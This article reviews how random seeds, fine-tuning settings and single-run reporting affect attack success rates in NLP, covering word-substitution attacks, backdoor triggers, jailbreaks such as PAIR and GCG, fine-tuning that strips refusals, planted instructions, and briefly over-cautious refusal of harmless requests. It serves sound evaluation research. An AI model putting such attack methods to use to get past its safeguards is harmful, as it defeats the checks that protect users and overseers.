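# Single-run reporting of attack success in NLP: how seeds and fine-tuning settings change the result

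## What an attack success rate measures and why it varies between runs

An adversarial attack on a language model is a deliberate attempt to make the model do something its developers did not intend, such as mislabel a film review, comply with a request it should refuse, or produce a chosen output whenever a certain phrase appears. The model under attack is called the victim model. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) build these attacks to find out how fragile models are. They usually report the outcome as one number, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

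An attack success rate often comes from one run, in which researchers train the victim model, run the attack and score the result once. Single-run reporting means publishing that rate without any measure of how it varies between runs. Because training and many attacks involve chance, a second run would give a somewhat different rate, and a reader who sees only one run cannot tell how different it would be.

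A stronger complaint is that single-run reporting makes attacks look more powerful than they are. This is true only if single runs are the norm, results vary widely between runs, and published results tend to be too high. The first two conditions do not imply the third, because a run picked at random gives a noisy estimate that is right on average. The upward bias comes from a selection effect, in which someone reports a run because it came out well.

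### Counting successes

The arithmetic is simplest for a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories such as positive and negative. The attacker rewords an input slightly and succeeds if the label changes from right to wrong. Inputs that the victim already mislabels need no attack, so attack software skips them, as TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, the guide to an open-source attack library, explains. Two measures follow:

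attack success rate = inputs the attack flips ÷ inputs the victim classified correctly before the attack

after-attack accuracy = inputs the victim still classifies correctly after the attack ÷ all inputs

If a victim model classifies 900 of 1,000 inputs correctly and the attack flips 720 of those, the attack success rate is 720/900, or 80%. The model still classifies 180 inputs correctly, so its after-attack accuracy is 180/1,000, or 18%. After-attack accuracy always equals the accuracy before the attack times the share of attacks that fail, here 0.90 × 0.20.

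Papers use different denominators for attack success rate. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026), which attacks detectors of machine-written text, uses the formula above. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides the flipped inputs by the whole test set, which would turn the 80% in the example into 72% even if the attack flipped exactly the same inputs. Readers can convert one rate into the other if a paper reports accuracy before the attack, accuracy under attack and success rate together, as the benchmark study *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) does.

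The usual denominator depends on the victim, which makes runs harder to compare. If a retrained victim classifies 880 inputs correctly instead of 900, and 180 still survive the attack, the success rate falls from 80% (720/900) to 79.5% (700/880), even though after-attack accuracy is unchanged.

### Four kinds of attack, and who has to train the victim

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks. According to the OECD's summary, it covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive systems, and adds supply chain attacks, prompt injection and misuse for generative systems. For repeated runs, it is more useful to divide attacks more coarsely, by whether the researcher has to train anything. If so, attack success varies between victims trained by the same recipe with different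 seeds (victim variance). Attack variance is the variation between runs of the same attack on the same victim with different seeds.

A test-time attack alters the input to a trained model. Attacks that reword a classifier's input are one example. The researcher can download an existing classifier or train one for the purpose.

A backdoor attack tampers with a model's training so that a chosen trigger, such as a rare word, later makes the model produce the attacker's output. Measuring the attack therefore requires training a victim model.

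A jailbreak is a test-time attack on a model that generates text. The attacker transforms a harmful request, or changes the settings around the model, until the model complies. The victim is usually a released model with only one version, which outsiders cannot retrain with other seeds. The attack success rate could still vary between training runs of the victim, but outsiders cannot measure that variation.

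A fine-tuning attack is further training that removes a model's safety behaviour, whether or not anyone intended this. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, stress the unintended case, in which developers who adapt a model on harmless, general-purpose data can remove its refusals without noticing. Because the training is the attack, every run produces a new victim model, and variance in the victim can't be separated from variance in the attack.

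Jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks need a different way of counting successes, because a free-form answer has no correct label to flip. Researchers give the model a list of harmful requests, and a judge, either a person or (far more cheaply) another model, decides whether each answer counts as compliance. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the resulting rate is the share of requests that succeeded, not the share of attempts. Some studies draw one answer per request. Others draw dozens or hundreds and count the request as a success if any of them passes, which yields a higher rate from the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend treating a published rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, and specifying exactly what that probability is before comparing two rates.

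That way of looking at it also helps with variation between runs. An estimate has an error, and the error has sources.

### What a seed changes

The random seed is the number that starts the generator software uses to make random choices. In fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset for a particular task or behaviour, the seed determines the order of the training examples and which parts of the network dropout, a common training method, switches off at each step. When a researcher adds a new output layer to turn the model into a classifier, the seed also sets that layer's initial weights. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, list all three and add the scheduling of work on the graphics processor, which can make two runs differ even when the seed is the same. Larger models are often fine-tuned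 with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged; the seed then sets the initial values of the added matrices.

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) showed how much random seeds can affect results in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, where they fine-tuned BERT, then the standard pretrained model, 2,100 times. They used four language-understanding tasks from GLUE and kept every hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training, such as the learning rate, the number of epochs or the batch size) fixed. They varied only two seeds, one for the new layer's initial weights and one for data order. The new layer held 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters. On each of three small tasks they crossed 25 weight seeds with 25 order seeds, for 625 runs, and on a larger task they crossed 15 with 15.

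On RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples and tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.9 points across runs. On the sentiment task SST, which has 67,000 examples, the standard deviation was 0.28 points. Part of the difference comes from failed runs. On the small tasks, some models diverged during training and scored about as well as a model that always guesses the most common label. The scores therefore form two clusters, with most runs scoring well and a few near that baseline, so the standard deviation describes them only roughly.

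Fixing one of the seeds barely reduced the variation between runs. The deviation on RTE was 6.6 points with the new layer's weights held constant and 6.7 with data order held constant. If the two had acted independently and contributed equally, fixing either would have reduced the deviation to about 4.9. Five years later, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found the same pattern in models of 300 million parameters trained from scratch. Varying only the initial weights, or only the data order, reproduced nearly all of the spread in final loss that came from varying both. A small disturbance anywhere seems to be enough to change the course of training, so a researcher who controls one source of randomness should not expect to remove half the variation.

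Dodge and colleagues' best run on RTE reached 77.3% on validation data, where earlier papers had reported about 70% for the same model. The only differences were the seeds and the number of tries.

Results also vary between seeds with RoBERTa-large, a stronger successor to BERT. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) tested it on 13 tasks from GLUE and its harder sequel, SuperGLUE, with five seeds per task. They call their measure of spread a variance, but their formula gives a standard deviation, and the figures appear to be in percentage points. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was 0.07 points on QQP, which asks whether two questions are duplicates, and 18.2 points on the SuperGLUE version of RTE.

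The GLUE version of RTE, nearly the same size, varied by only 0.47. Three good runs and two collapsed ones would produce roughly a mean of 69.6% with a deviation of 18, so the large deviation probably reflects failed training rather than similar variation across all runs. One listed difference between the two set-ups is the learning rate, which was twice as high in the unstable one. Five seeds are too few to show whether that was the cause, but the difference is a reason not to attribute a "seed effect" to the task alone.

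The study's second measure is more useful for attacks. For every pair of runs, Zhou and colleagues measured how often the two models gave the same label to the same input. On QQP, average accuracy is 92% and barely changes between runs, yet two runs still disagree on 4% of the inputs. Because QQP has two labels, exactly one model is right in each disagreement. Each model is right on about half of these inputs, or 2% of the total, so the two runs have about the same accuracy.

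An attack is run only on the inputs that a particular victim model classified correctly, so two victims with the same accuracy are attacked on slightly different sets. Inputs whose predicted label changes between seeds presumably lie close to the victim's decision boundary, where a small rewording is most likely to change the prediction. Steady accuracy on ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence that attack success is also steady, and the spread of attack success must be measured separately.

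Newer work on ordinary accuracy shows that seeds can matter a great deal in current models, though some recipes are stable. *Persuasion Index* (2026) trained RoBERTa with ten seeds per dataset and reports a mean accuracy of 0.697 with a deviation of 0.139 on one dataset, and a deviation of 0.022 on another. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used LoRA to make a much larger model reason in Greek. Three seeds gave 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 points, a range larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been trying to interpret. The deviation of 4.4 points is a loose estimate because it comes from only three runs, one of which collapsed. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a deviation of 0.3 points between three training runs of its method for mathematical reasoning, no more than the noise of the evaluation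 itself. A single run does not show whether a paper's recipe is stable.

### The parts of the variance

The victim's seed is one of five places where chance or arbitrary choice can enter a reported rate. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, trace noise in attack evaluations through the choice of dataset, the optimisation of the attack, the generation of responses and the judging. Adding the training of the victim gives a rough sum:

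variance of the rate ≈ σ²(victim seed) + σ²(hyperparameters) + σ²(attack seed) + p(1 − p)/n + σ²(output sampling and judging)

Here each σ is a standard deviation, p is the underlying success rate and n is the number of inputs attacked.

Hyperparameters are a source of variation even though nobody draws them at random. Two laboratories that follow the same recipe may settle on different learning rates, and the search for good settings is itself partly random. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, ran 20 independent searches with each of three standard search methods and found that the outcome varied on average about as much as it did with different initial weights. The attack seed matters only when an attack searches at random for word substitutions or prompts, rather than following fixed rules.

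The term p(1 − p)/n is the ordinary sampling variance of a proportion, as in an opinion poll. It covers the variation that comes from which inputs happened to be tested. A model that writes text adds a second source of variation, because it may answer the same request differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the two with the law of total variance, which says that the total variance equals the variance of the expected score between questions plus the average variance within a question. With one answer per request, p(1 − p)/n already includes both, so the last term covers only the variation from judging.

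Researchers can also switch off output sampling. Fraser and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most likely next word, and at 0.7, where it chooses partly at random. Any difference between victim models at temperature 0 comes from the training seed, while at 0.7 sampling adds to the variation.

Unlike the other sources of variation, a judge's errors are mostly systematic, so rerunning the experiment with the same judge repeats them. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected rate as the judge's true positive rate times the real success rate, plus its false positive rate times the real failure rate. Suppose attacks on two models really succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. If it recognises 90% of real successes on one model but also passes 30% of failures, the expected rate is 60%. If the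 corresponding figures on the other model are 76% and 16%, the expected rate is 46%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that such mistakes are common. Four automatic judges, checked against 6,642 human labels, did only slightly better than chance on average, and false positives accounted for part of many attacks' success rates. The test was hard, though, because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right.

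*CyclicJudge* (2026) shows why this kind of error persists. In its evaluations of conversation on the MT-Bench benchmark, the scenario was the largest source of variation in a single score, but the judge's offset, its general leniency or severity, accounted for more than 94% of the variance of the benchmark result. Averaging over more scenarios reduces the effect of differences between them but doesn't reduce the offset, because every item shares it.

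The five parts are not strictly additive. Bouthillier and colleagues note this about their own measurements, and the results above on weights and data order also show it. The parts have no fixed ranking either. In Bouthillier and colleagues' five case studies, two of them with BERT, resampling the data produced the most variance, and initial weights generally produced less than half as much. Yuan and Zobel trained each of their models with 100 seeds and found nearly the reverse on a sentiment task, where BERT's accuracy had a deviation of 6.5 points between seeds and 0.5 points when they resampled the test set. On their fake-news task, the deviation was 0.9 points between seeds and 1.8 from resampling. They did not tune the models to each dataset, which may have made training less stable. Test sets also differ in size, and a small one makes sampling error look more important.

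### Why more test inputs do not help much

A victim model's seed affects the results for every input in the run, just as a judge's offset affects every score that judge gives. Suppose an attack's success rate averages 80% over all the victims a training recipe could produce, and that the rates for individual victims, if measured on unlimited inputs, would have a standard deviation of 4 points. A researcher trains one victim and attacks it on 500 inputs.

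The sampling error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points. Leaving the other sources aside, the total error is √(4² + 1.8²), or 4.4 points. Attacking ten times as many inputs would reduce the sampling error to 0.6 points, but the total only to 4.0.

The usual 95% confidence interval over test inputs extends 1.96 times the sampling error on either side of the measured success rate. The last column below shows the chance that this interval contains the recipe's average, if both kinds of error are normally distributed.

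| Inputs attacked | Sampling error (points) | Total deviation (points) | 95% interval over inputs | Chance of containing the recipe's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 5.7 | ±7.8 | 83% |
| 500 | 1.8 | 4.4 | ±3.5 | 58% |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 4.0 | ±1.1 | 22% |

A confidence interval over test inputs gives a range for the success rate that one particular victim model would show on more inputs of the same kind. This is useful to someone about to deploy that model. Attack papers usually make wider claims, about an attack or a type of model, and the interval does not cover variation between victims. Adding test inputs narrows the interval but still leaves out that variation, so the interval becomes a worse measure of uncertainty about the wider claim.

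Attacking several victim models on the same 500 inputs shows how much training matters, but not how much the result depends on which inputs were chosen. Wang's point about repeated evaluations applies here, since the spread between reruns on a fixed set of questions leaves out the variation from choosing different questions.

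## How attack papers report their runs

The charge of overestimation assumes that most attack papers report a single run. There is less evidence for that than one might expect.

### A count for NLP in general

The closest survey of how papers use random seeds covers NLP as a whole, not just attack papers. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, for articles containing both "random seed" and "neural network". Of the 100 results, 85 were relevant. Bethard read these articles, which dated from 2015 to 2021, and assigned each to one of five uses of seeds.

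| Use of seeds | Articles | Verdict | Bethard's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train with several seeds and keep the model that does best on validation data | 12 | Safe | The seed is a hyperparameter, so researchers should tune it like any other |
| Train with several seeds and let the models vote | 13 | Safe | Combining models is an effective way to improve predictions |
| Measure how much results change with the seed | 12 | Safe | This describes how sensitive a model is, without ranking it against another |
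| Use a single fixed seed | 24 | Risky | The same seed can still give different results, and an untuned seed understates what the model could achieve |
| Compare two models by varying only their seeds | 24 | Risky | Most seeds give a model below its best, and seeds alone cover a small, biased slice of the versions that other hyperparameters would produce |

Bethard found a risky use of seeds in 48 of the 85 articles (56%), but only the 24 articles with a fixed seed (28%) made a single run. The other 61 trained with several seeds. Bethard's verdicts also can't be applied directly to attacks, because keeping the best of several models is safe when the aim is to build a good model, but keeping the best of several attack runs produces a selection effect.

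The 28% is probably too low, because the search missed every article that used a neural network without mentioning a seed, and Bethard thinks those articles likely used one fixed seed. The analysis also found no improvement over time. Most years had about as many risky uses as safe ones.

Bethard expects a result from a single fixed seed to underestimate performance, since a team that tried several seeds and kept the best would score higher. Likewise, an attacker who tries one seed instead of ten will tend to underestimate the attack's success rate.

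We found no comparable count of attack papers. Eleven papers on attacks and defences, published between 2019 and 2026, illustrate the range of reporting practices. We did not choose them at random, so they cannot show how common each practice is.

### When the number of runs is missing

Many later papers use TextFooler, an attack that swaps important words for synonyms, as a baseline. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, tested it on three kinds of classifier for each of seven datasets, using 1,000 test examples per dataset, and reported one after-attack accuracy for each pairing. On IMDB film reviews, for example, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%. Their account of the set-up and main results includes no seed, number of runs or spread. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020), which describes a successor to TextFooler, also omits this information. Both attacks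 follow fixed rules, so repeating one on the same victim model should give the same result, but the reported figures don't show how another victim would have fared.

When a paper doesn't state the number of runs, its figures could come from a single run or be averages over several, and it can be hard to tell which. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) is an example. It compares ways of choosing which training examples to poison, across 48 combinations of model, dataset and backdoor attack, and gives one success rate per combination and method. For three of the four attacks, 143 of the 144 published rates are multiples of 1/300, after rounding. One run over 300 inputs would produce that pattern, but so would the average of three runs over 100 inputs each.

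The missing detail matters here because some of the victim models seem not to have learned their task. Choosing poisoned examples with Kirci and Gursoy's best method, rather than at random, raised the average success rate from 42.2% to 67.7%. But one RoBERTa victim in the random condition classified only 49.9% of ordinary film reviews correctly, about the rate expected from guessing, and the attack on it never succeeded. RoBERTa trained on clean data reached 92.2%. On the hate-speech dataset, 13 of the 16 RoBERTa results show an accuracy of exactly 86.0%, often with a success rate of zero. Those models probably gave almost every ordinary comment the most common label.

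Seven of the 48 combinations show one of these signs in either the random condition or the best method. Excluding those seven lowers the average gain from 25.5 points to 20.6. The method still looks better than random choice, but about a fifth of its published gain probably comes from failed training.

Testing many models can partly make up for not repeating runs. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier becomes easier to attack if it first trains on a related task. They fine-tuned ten models on 600 examples from each of three target tasks, with and without earlier training on 12,000 examples from another task. They attacked the resulting classifiers with two word-substitution attacks, TextFooler and A2T. The earlier training raised attack success in 88 of 120 comparisons.

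The pattern is fairly consistent, but the 120 comparisons are not independent because they share 30 baselines. Each result without earlier training is the baseline for four comparisons, so a single victim model that happened to be hard to attack could produce four apparent increases. The training sets of 600 examples are also much smaller than RTE's, where Dodge and colleagues saw accuracy vary by 6.9 points between seeds. Turbal and colleagues do not report the number of runs or any measure of spread, so a reader cannot tell whether small changes, such as GPT-2's rise from 46.3% to 47.2% on hate speech, exceed the variation between retraining runs.

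### One run, openly stated

Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) used seed 42 for all training and evaluation in *destroR*, which tests sentiment classifiers for Bangla. In their limitations section, they note that the results are therefore point estimates without confidence intervals, and they name replication with several seeds as the most important next step. They also list the fixed seed among the features that make their work reproducible, which is one of the uses of a fixed seed that Bethard considers risky.

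Some conclusions can be less affected by single-run reporting than others. In one comparison of three ways to train models to resist attacks, each published attack success rate is an average over 20 victim models (five models on four datasets). If retraining a victim changes its rate with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two such averages would have a standard deviation of 4 × √(2/20), or about 1.3 points.

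Under that assumption, the 4.5-point gap between the best and worst training methods against the strongest attack is probably real, but the 0.2-point gap between the two best methods against another attack means very little. Ahmed and colleagues count both gaps in favour of the same training method.

*Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), which studies backdoors in models that generate both text and images, gives no error bars for repeated training, on the grounds that repeating every experiment would require too much computation. As substitutes, it offers success rates that are each measured over 1,000 outputs and trends that agree across model architectures and attack scenarios.

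The first substitute limits the sampling error to 1.6 points but does not address victim variance. Agreement between architectures is better evidence, because each architecture needs its own training run. It is stronger evidence that the attacks work than that any particular percentage is accurate.

### Papers that repeat the experiment

Repeated runs in this field date back to at least 2020. In *Mischief*, de Wynter (2020) measured how much performance four language models lose when the letters inside words are scrambled. De Wynter noticed that results varied considerably between experiments and averaged ten seeds for each of 640 experiments, for a total of 6,400 runs. The paper reports losses in task performance, of up to about 20%, rather than attack success rates.

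Even these averages leave out some of the least stable results, because De Wynter dropped two tasks that were too sensitive to changes in the experiment. A separate chart, on whether training with scrambled text improves accuracy on normal text, shows the best performance rather than the average.

Yang, Roth and colleagues (2022) averaged results over three runs in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*. They tested label smoothing, a training method that discourages overconfident predictions, against TextFooler and other attacks. An appendix gives the standard deviation as less than 2% when the training and test data come from the same dataset, but does not explain what changed between runs.

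Assuming a standard deviation of 2 points for models trained with and without label smoothing, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard deviation of 2 × √(2/3), or about 1.6 points. Label smoothing lowered one attack's success rate on news articles from 52.7% to 30.5%, far more than chance would explain. It lowered another attack's success rate on a sentence-comparison task only from 74.95% to 74.82%. Yang and colleagues still describe the smoothed models as more robust against every attack on every dataset.

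Some newer papers repeat the attack without retraining the victim model, which is the only option when the victim is a released chat model. *SALSA* (2026) tests a jailbreak that draws its prompts at random from a trained generator. Across five seeds, the attack's success rate against Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, averaged 98.6% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The main results use a single run near the bottom of that range, so they slightly understate the attack's average success rate.

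The spread could be larger for other victims. No run can score more than 1.4 points above an average of 98.6%, whereas an attack that succeeds half the time has far more room to vary. All five runs also used the same generator, so they do not show how retraining it would change the result.

*Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) found much more variation in a search for security failures in a system using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. With five seeds, the search produced between 0 and 16 findings per configuration, and no configuration was consistently best. These are counts, not success rates, so they cannot be compared with the other figures. The study concludes that results from one seed are unreliable, and that the running average seemed to settle after three or four seeds.

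The second conclusion is weak because a running average always moves less as runs accumulate. The fifth run can shift it by only a fifth of the distance between that run and the average of the first four, so almost any series of five would look as if it were settling.

The fullest reporting comes from a defence. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) trained its main detector with four seeds, and versions hardened against attack with three. For attack success it gives the mean, the standard deviation and a 95% confidence interval:

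interval = mean ± t × s/√n

Here, s is the standard deviation between runs, n is the number of runs, and t is a multiplier that grows when n is small. The interval extends 1.6 standard deviations on either side of the mean with four runs, and 2.5 with three. Losing one run out of four therefore widens the interval by more than half.

The table sets out what each paper discloses.

| Paper | Victim seeds | Attack seeds | Spread given | How the reported run was chosen |
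|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, 2019 | Not stated | Fixed rules | No | Not stated |
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | Not stated | Fixed rules | No | Not stated |
| de Wynter, 2020 | 10 | Not stated separately | No figures in the text | Average of ten |
| Yang and colleagues, 2022 | 3 runs, source of variation not stated | Not stated separately | Upper limit only | Average of three |
| Turbal and colleagues, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | No | Usually the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy |
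| Kirci and Gursoy, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | No | Not stated |
| Ahmed and colleagues, 2025 | 1 | 1 | No | Only seed used |
| *Token by Token, Compromised*, 2026 | 1, by implication | Not stated | No | Only run, by implication |
| *SALSA*, 2026 | Released model | 5, on one victim | Yes, on that victim | One run in the main results, reason not stated |
| *Large Empirical Case Study*, 2026 | Released model | 5 | Range | All five used |
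| *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, 2026 | 4, or 3 for hardened versions (detector) | Not stated | Yes | Average |

Six of the eleven papers give neither a spread nor any sign of repeated runs. Only two of those six indicate that they made one run, and the other four do not give the number. The sample is therefore stronger evidence that papers omit this information than that single runs are the norm. Other researchers have trained three victim models, and at least one attack paper reported the best of three seeds, which raises the separate issue of selection.

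### Why single runs persist

The reason researchers give most directly for reporting a single run is limited computing power. Ahmed and colleagues had 60 hardened models to train on a single consumer graphics card, and using three seeds would have raised that to 180. De Wynter ran 6,400 experiments while working at Amazon, where more computing power was probably available.

Attacking a model can take a long time, as can training it. Li and colleagues timed three attacks on IMDB reviews. Their own took 16 seconds per review, so 1,000 reviews would take about four and a half hours. TextFooler took 42 seconds per review, which would be about twelve hours for 1,000. A third attack, which searches with a genetic algorithm, took 2,582 seconds per review and would need about 30 days, which is probably why its results on this dataset cover only 50 reviews. Attacking each additional model would take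 as long again.

Another reason, and a scientifically better one, is that papers share victims. Jin and colleagues released their trained classifiers and test examples so that others could use them as a benchmark. When two attacks are tested on the same victim, neither can get an easier target through luck in training. But a whole series of papers can then depend on one training run. If the shared victim is unusually easy to fool, every attack on it looks stronger than it would on a typical victim, and later papers repeat the error instead of averaging it out.

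Baselines carried over from earlier papers have a similar effect. *BERT-ATTACK* reports TextFooler results on three datasets that exactly match those of Jin and colleagues, including the average number of queries per input (1,134 on IMDB). Li and colleagues may have copied the figures or rerun the attack on the released victim models. Both would give the same numbers because TextFooler follows fixed rules.

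The results on Yelp restaurant and business reviews are harder to explain. Both papers report 6.6% accuracy after TextFooler, but the victim model's accuracy before the attack is 97.0% in one and 95.6% in the other. A reader cannot tell whether the two attacks were run on the same model, which matters because BERT-Attack's lead over TextFooler is only 1.5 points.

A paper may repeat its own attack several times but report only one result for an older attack. *SALSA* compares the average of five runs of its attack with a single run of a rival attack, which scored 99.0%. That score is within the spread of the new attack's runs, but estimating how much the difference between the two attacks would vary requires repeating the rival attack as well.

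## How much results vary for attacks on finished models

The charge of overestimation also assumes that attack success varies widely from run to run. For attacks on models that have finished training, this is true only in some cases. Success rates moved by a percentage point or two when researchers retrained a victim model and repeated a fixed attack, but by zero to 37.5 points when they reran an attack that involves chance.

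### Retraining the victim

The most thorough test of variance between victim models uses named entity recognition, the task of finding names in a text and labelling them by type, such as person, place or disease. Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021), in *Breaking BERT*, fine-tuned three BERT models on each of four datasets, using three seeds. Their main attack replaces words around a name with synonyms until the model mislabels the name. The attack makes no random choices, so any difference between runs comes from the victim models.

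On CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of news text, the attack succeeded on 36.3% of the names the models had originally labelled correctly, with a reported spread of ±0.6 points. On the other three datasets, the rates were 42.2%, 20.2% and 38.8%, and no spread exceeded 0.9 points.

Dirkson and colleagues do not explain what ± stands for, but victim variance is small under either of two readings. If it is the standard deviation between the three victims, most retrained victims should fall within about a point of the average. If it is the standard error of the mean, the standard deviation is √3 times larger, or 1.1 points on CoNLL-2003.

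The spread is small enough to support some comparisons between models. Under attack, SciBERT, a version of BERT trained from scratch on scientific text, mislabelled 26.4% of disease names, while ordinary BERT mislabelled 20.2%. That gap of 6.2 points is many times the spread. BioBERT, a biomedical version of BERT, mislabelled 20.9%, which is too close to BERT's rate to distinguish with only three victim models of each kind.

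The choice of test sentences may matter more than the seed. In a separate comparison on CoNLL-2003, the same attack has a success rate of 37.3% (±0.5) instead of 36.3%. Dirkson and colleagues do not explain the difference, but a different random sample of sentences would be enough to produce it, since the sampling error of a single rate is about 1.3 points with at most 1,343 names to attack.

A much newer model gives a similar result. Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, attacked Laya, an open model that reads a text and picks one of several named options without writing anything. They trained two victims by the same recipe with different seeds and gave both exactly the same attacked inputs. Without an attack, each victim chose correctly on 87.1% of the 566 test items. Sentences planted in the text to push the model towards a wrong option succeeded 31.2% of the time on one victim and 29.5%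 on the other, averaged over 25 such sentences. (The abstract lists a second seed among the runs that never took place, but this probably refers to the versions hardened against attack, which had one seed each.)

The wording of the attack affected the success rate far more than the seed did. On one victim model, five wordings of the same kind of planted sentence had success rates from 27% to 45%.

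Across all 13 types of attack, success rates on the two victim models differed by 1.1 points on average, and Khan and P treat any smaller difference as indistinguishable from seed noise. A stricter threshold would be safer. If seed differences follow a normal distribution, about 42% of them are larger than their average size, and chance alone would produce a gap of 2.7 points or more about one time in 20. Their main result is well above that threshold, since training on attacked examples cut the success of new planted sentences from 33% to 3%.

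### Equal rates, different inputs

Zhou and colleagues' retrained models had the same accuracy but gave different predictions on individual inputs, and the same can happen with attack success. Suppose an attack fools a victim model on 400 of 1,000 inputs. After retraining, the attack might fail on 60 of those inputs and succeed on 60 others, so the success rate would still be 40% even though 120 outcomes had changed.

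The rate can look stable even if the changes don't balance exactly. If each of the 120 changed outcomes is equally likely to be a new success or a new failure, the number of successes typically shifts by √120, or about 11, which moves the rate by 1.1 points. By the same arithmetic, the spread of 0.6 points on CoNLL-2003 is compatible with about one name in ten changing its outcome between one victim and the next.

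In a second attack by Dirkson and colleagues, which replaces the name itself with another of the same type, a stable success rate hid differences in how the victim models failed. On CoNLL-2003, the attack succeeded on 97.5% of names, with a spread of only 0.04 points. On average, the models missed the name altogether in 21.3% of successful attacks and gave it the wrong type in the rest, but the spread on those shares was 12.3 points. Some of that variation may come from the attack, which draws its candidate replacements at random.

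Di Giovanni and Brambilla (2020), in *EFSG*, tested whether inputs that fool one model also fool others. Their attack evolves meaningless strings of words that a classifier wrongly accepts, either as grammatical English (the CoLA task) or as a paraphrase of a given sentence (MRPC). They ran it five times against one fine-tuned BERT model, then gave the resulting strings to four other BERT models fine-tuned in the same way. These four models wrongly accepted about 99% of the strings on CoLA and 97% on MRPC.

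The study also uses a stricter definition of success, which requires the victim's confidence score for the string to exceed a high threshold. Three-quarters of the genuine positive examples in the training data score above this threshold, which is 0.975 out of 1 for CoLA. Only about 40% of the CoLA strings and 60% of the MRPC strings that fooled the first victim by this standard also fooled the others. Di Giovanni and Brambilla conclude that the models' weaknesses do not depend on the fine-tuning run, but their figures support this only for ordinary errors, not for high-confidence ones.

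Two features of the test probably exaggerate the drop. The search tuned every string to the first victim model, so the strings were less likely to work on the others. The confidence thresholds also stayed fixed, so a retrained model with slightly lower confidence in all its predictions would count as harder to fool. A new search against each new victim model might well find other strings that raise the success rate again.

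Researchers who save successful inputs and replay them on a retrained model measure how well old inputs transfer. This can underestimate the attack's success rate and make the retrained model look safer than it is.

Reseeding changed less than switching to another model did. BERT-large, a bigger version, wrongly accepted 84% of the CoLA strings, and RoBERTa accepted 48%.

### Rerunning the attack

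*MIXAT* (2025) has the most varied evidence on how much attack results change between runs. It introduces MixAT, a method for training chat models to resist jailbreaks. An appendix reports three runs each of five published jailbreaks on three versions of Zephyr-7B, an open model: one with no added defence, one trained with an earlier defence called CAT, and one trained with MixAT. Each run used 40 harmful requests.

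Jailbreaks succeeded almost every time against the undefended version and almost never against the MixAT version, so the results for those two had little room to vary. The CAT version was in between. PAIR, a jailbreak that uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request, had success rates of 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% against CAT in three runs. Depending on the run, a reader who saw only one could think the defence failed on 17 of 40 requests or on two.

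Chance does not explain a difference that large. If every request had the same 21.7% chance of success in every run, the standard deviation between runs of 40 requests would be 6.5 points. The observed standard deviation is 19.1 points, and chance would produce a spread that wide about twice in 10,000 tries. PAIR works on each request separately, so something that affected whole runs probably changed, such as a setting or one of the models that write and judge the attacks. The only explanation suggested in the appendix is that it is hard to generate equally strong attacks each time. For the other four jailbreaks on the CAT version and all five on the other two versions, the spread is roughly what chance would produce with 40 requests, or less.

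The main results use the first run, in which the CAT version did worst against PAIR and worst overall, with at least one of the five jailbreaks succeeding on 70% of requests, compared with 40% and 55% in the other two runs. When the MixAT researchers tested PAIR on 240 requests, it succeeded on 20.8%, close to the average of the three small runs and about half the rate in the main results. Reporting a single run therefore made PAIR look stronger than it was and CAT, a rival defence, look weaker. The ranking of the defences still holds, because the MixAT version's worst overall result was 17.5%.

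In a separate test, the researchers retrained the MixAT version with three seeds. PAIR succeeded on 2.5%, 0% and 7.5% of requests. GCG, which searches for a string of text to append to the request, succeeded on 10%, 12.5% and 7.5%. Both attacks involve chance, so these differences reflect variation in the attacks as well as in the retrained models.

In each of the three runs, at least one of the two attacks succeeded on five of the 40 requests (12.5%), so the standard deviation is zero. Despite this match, the three victim models differed widely on a test of 250 harmless requests that over-cautious models tend to refuse, scoring 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8%.

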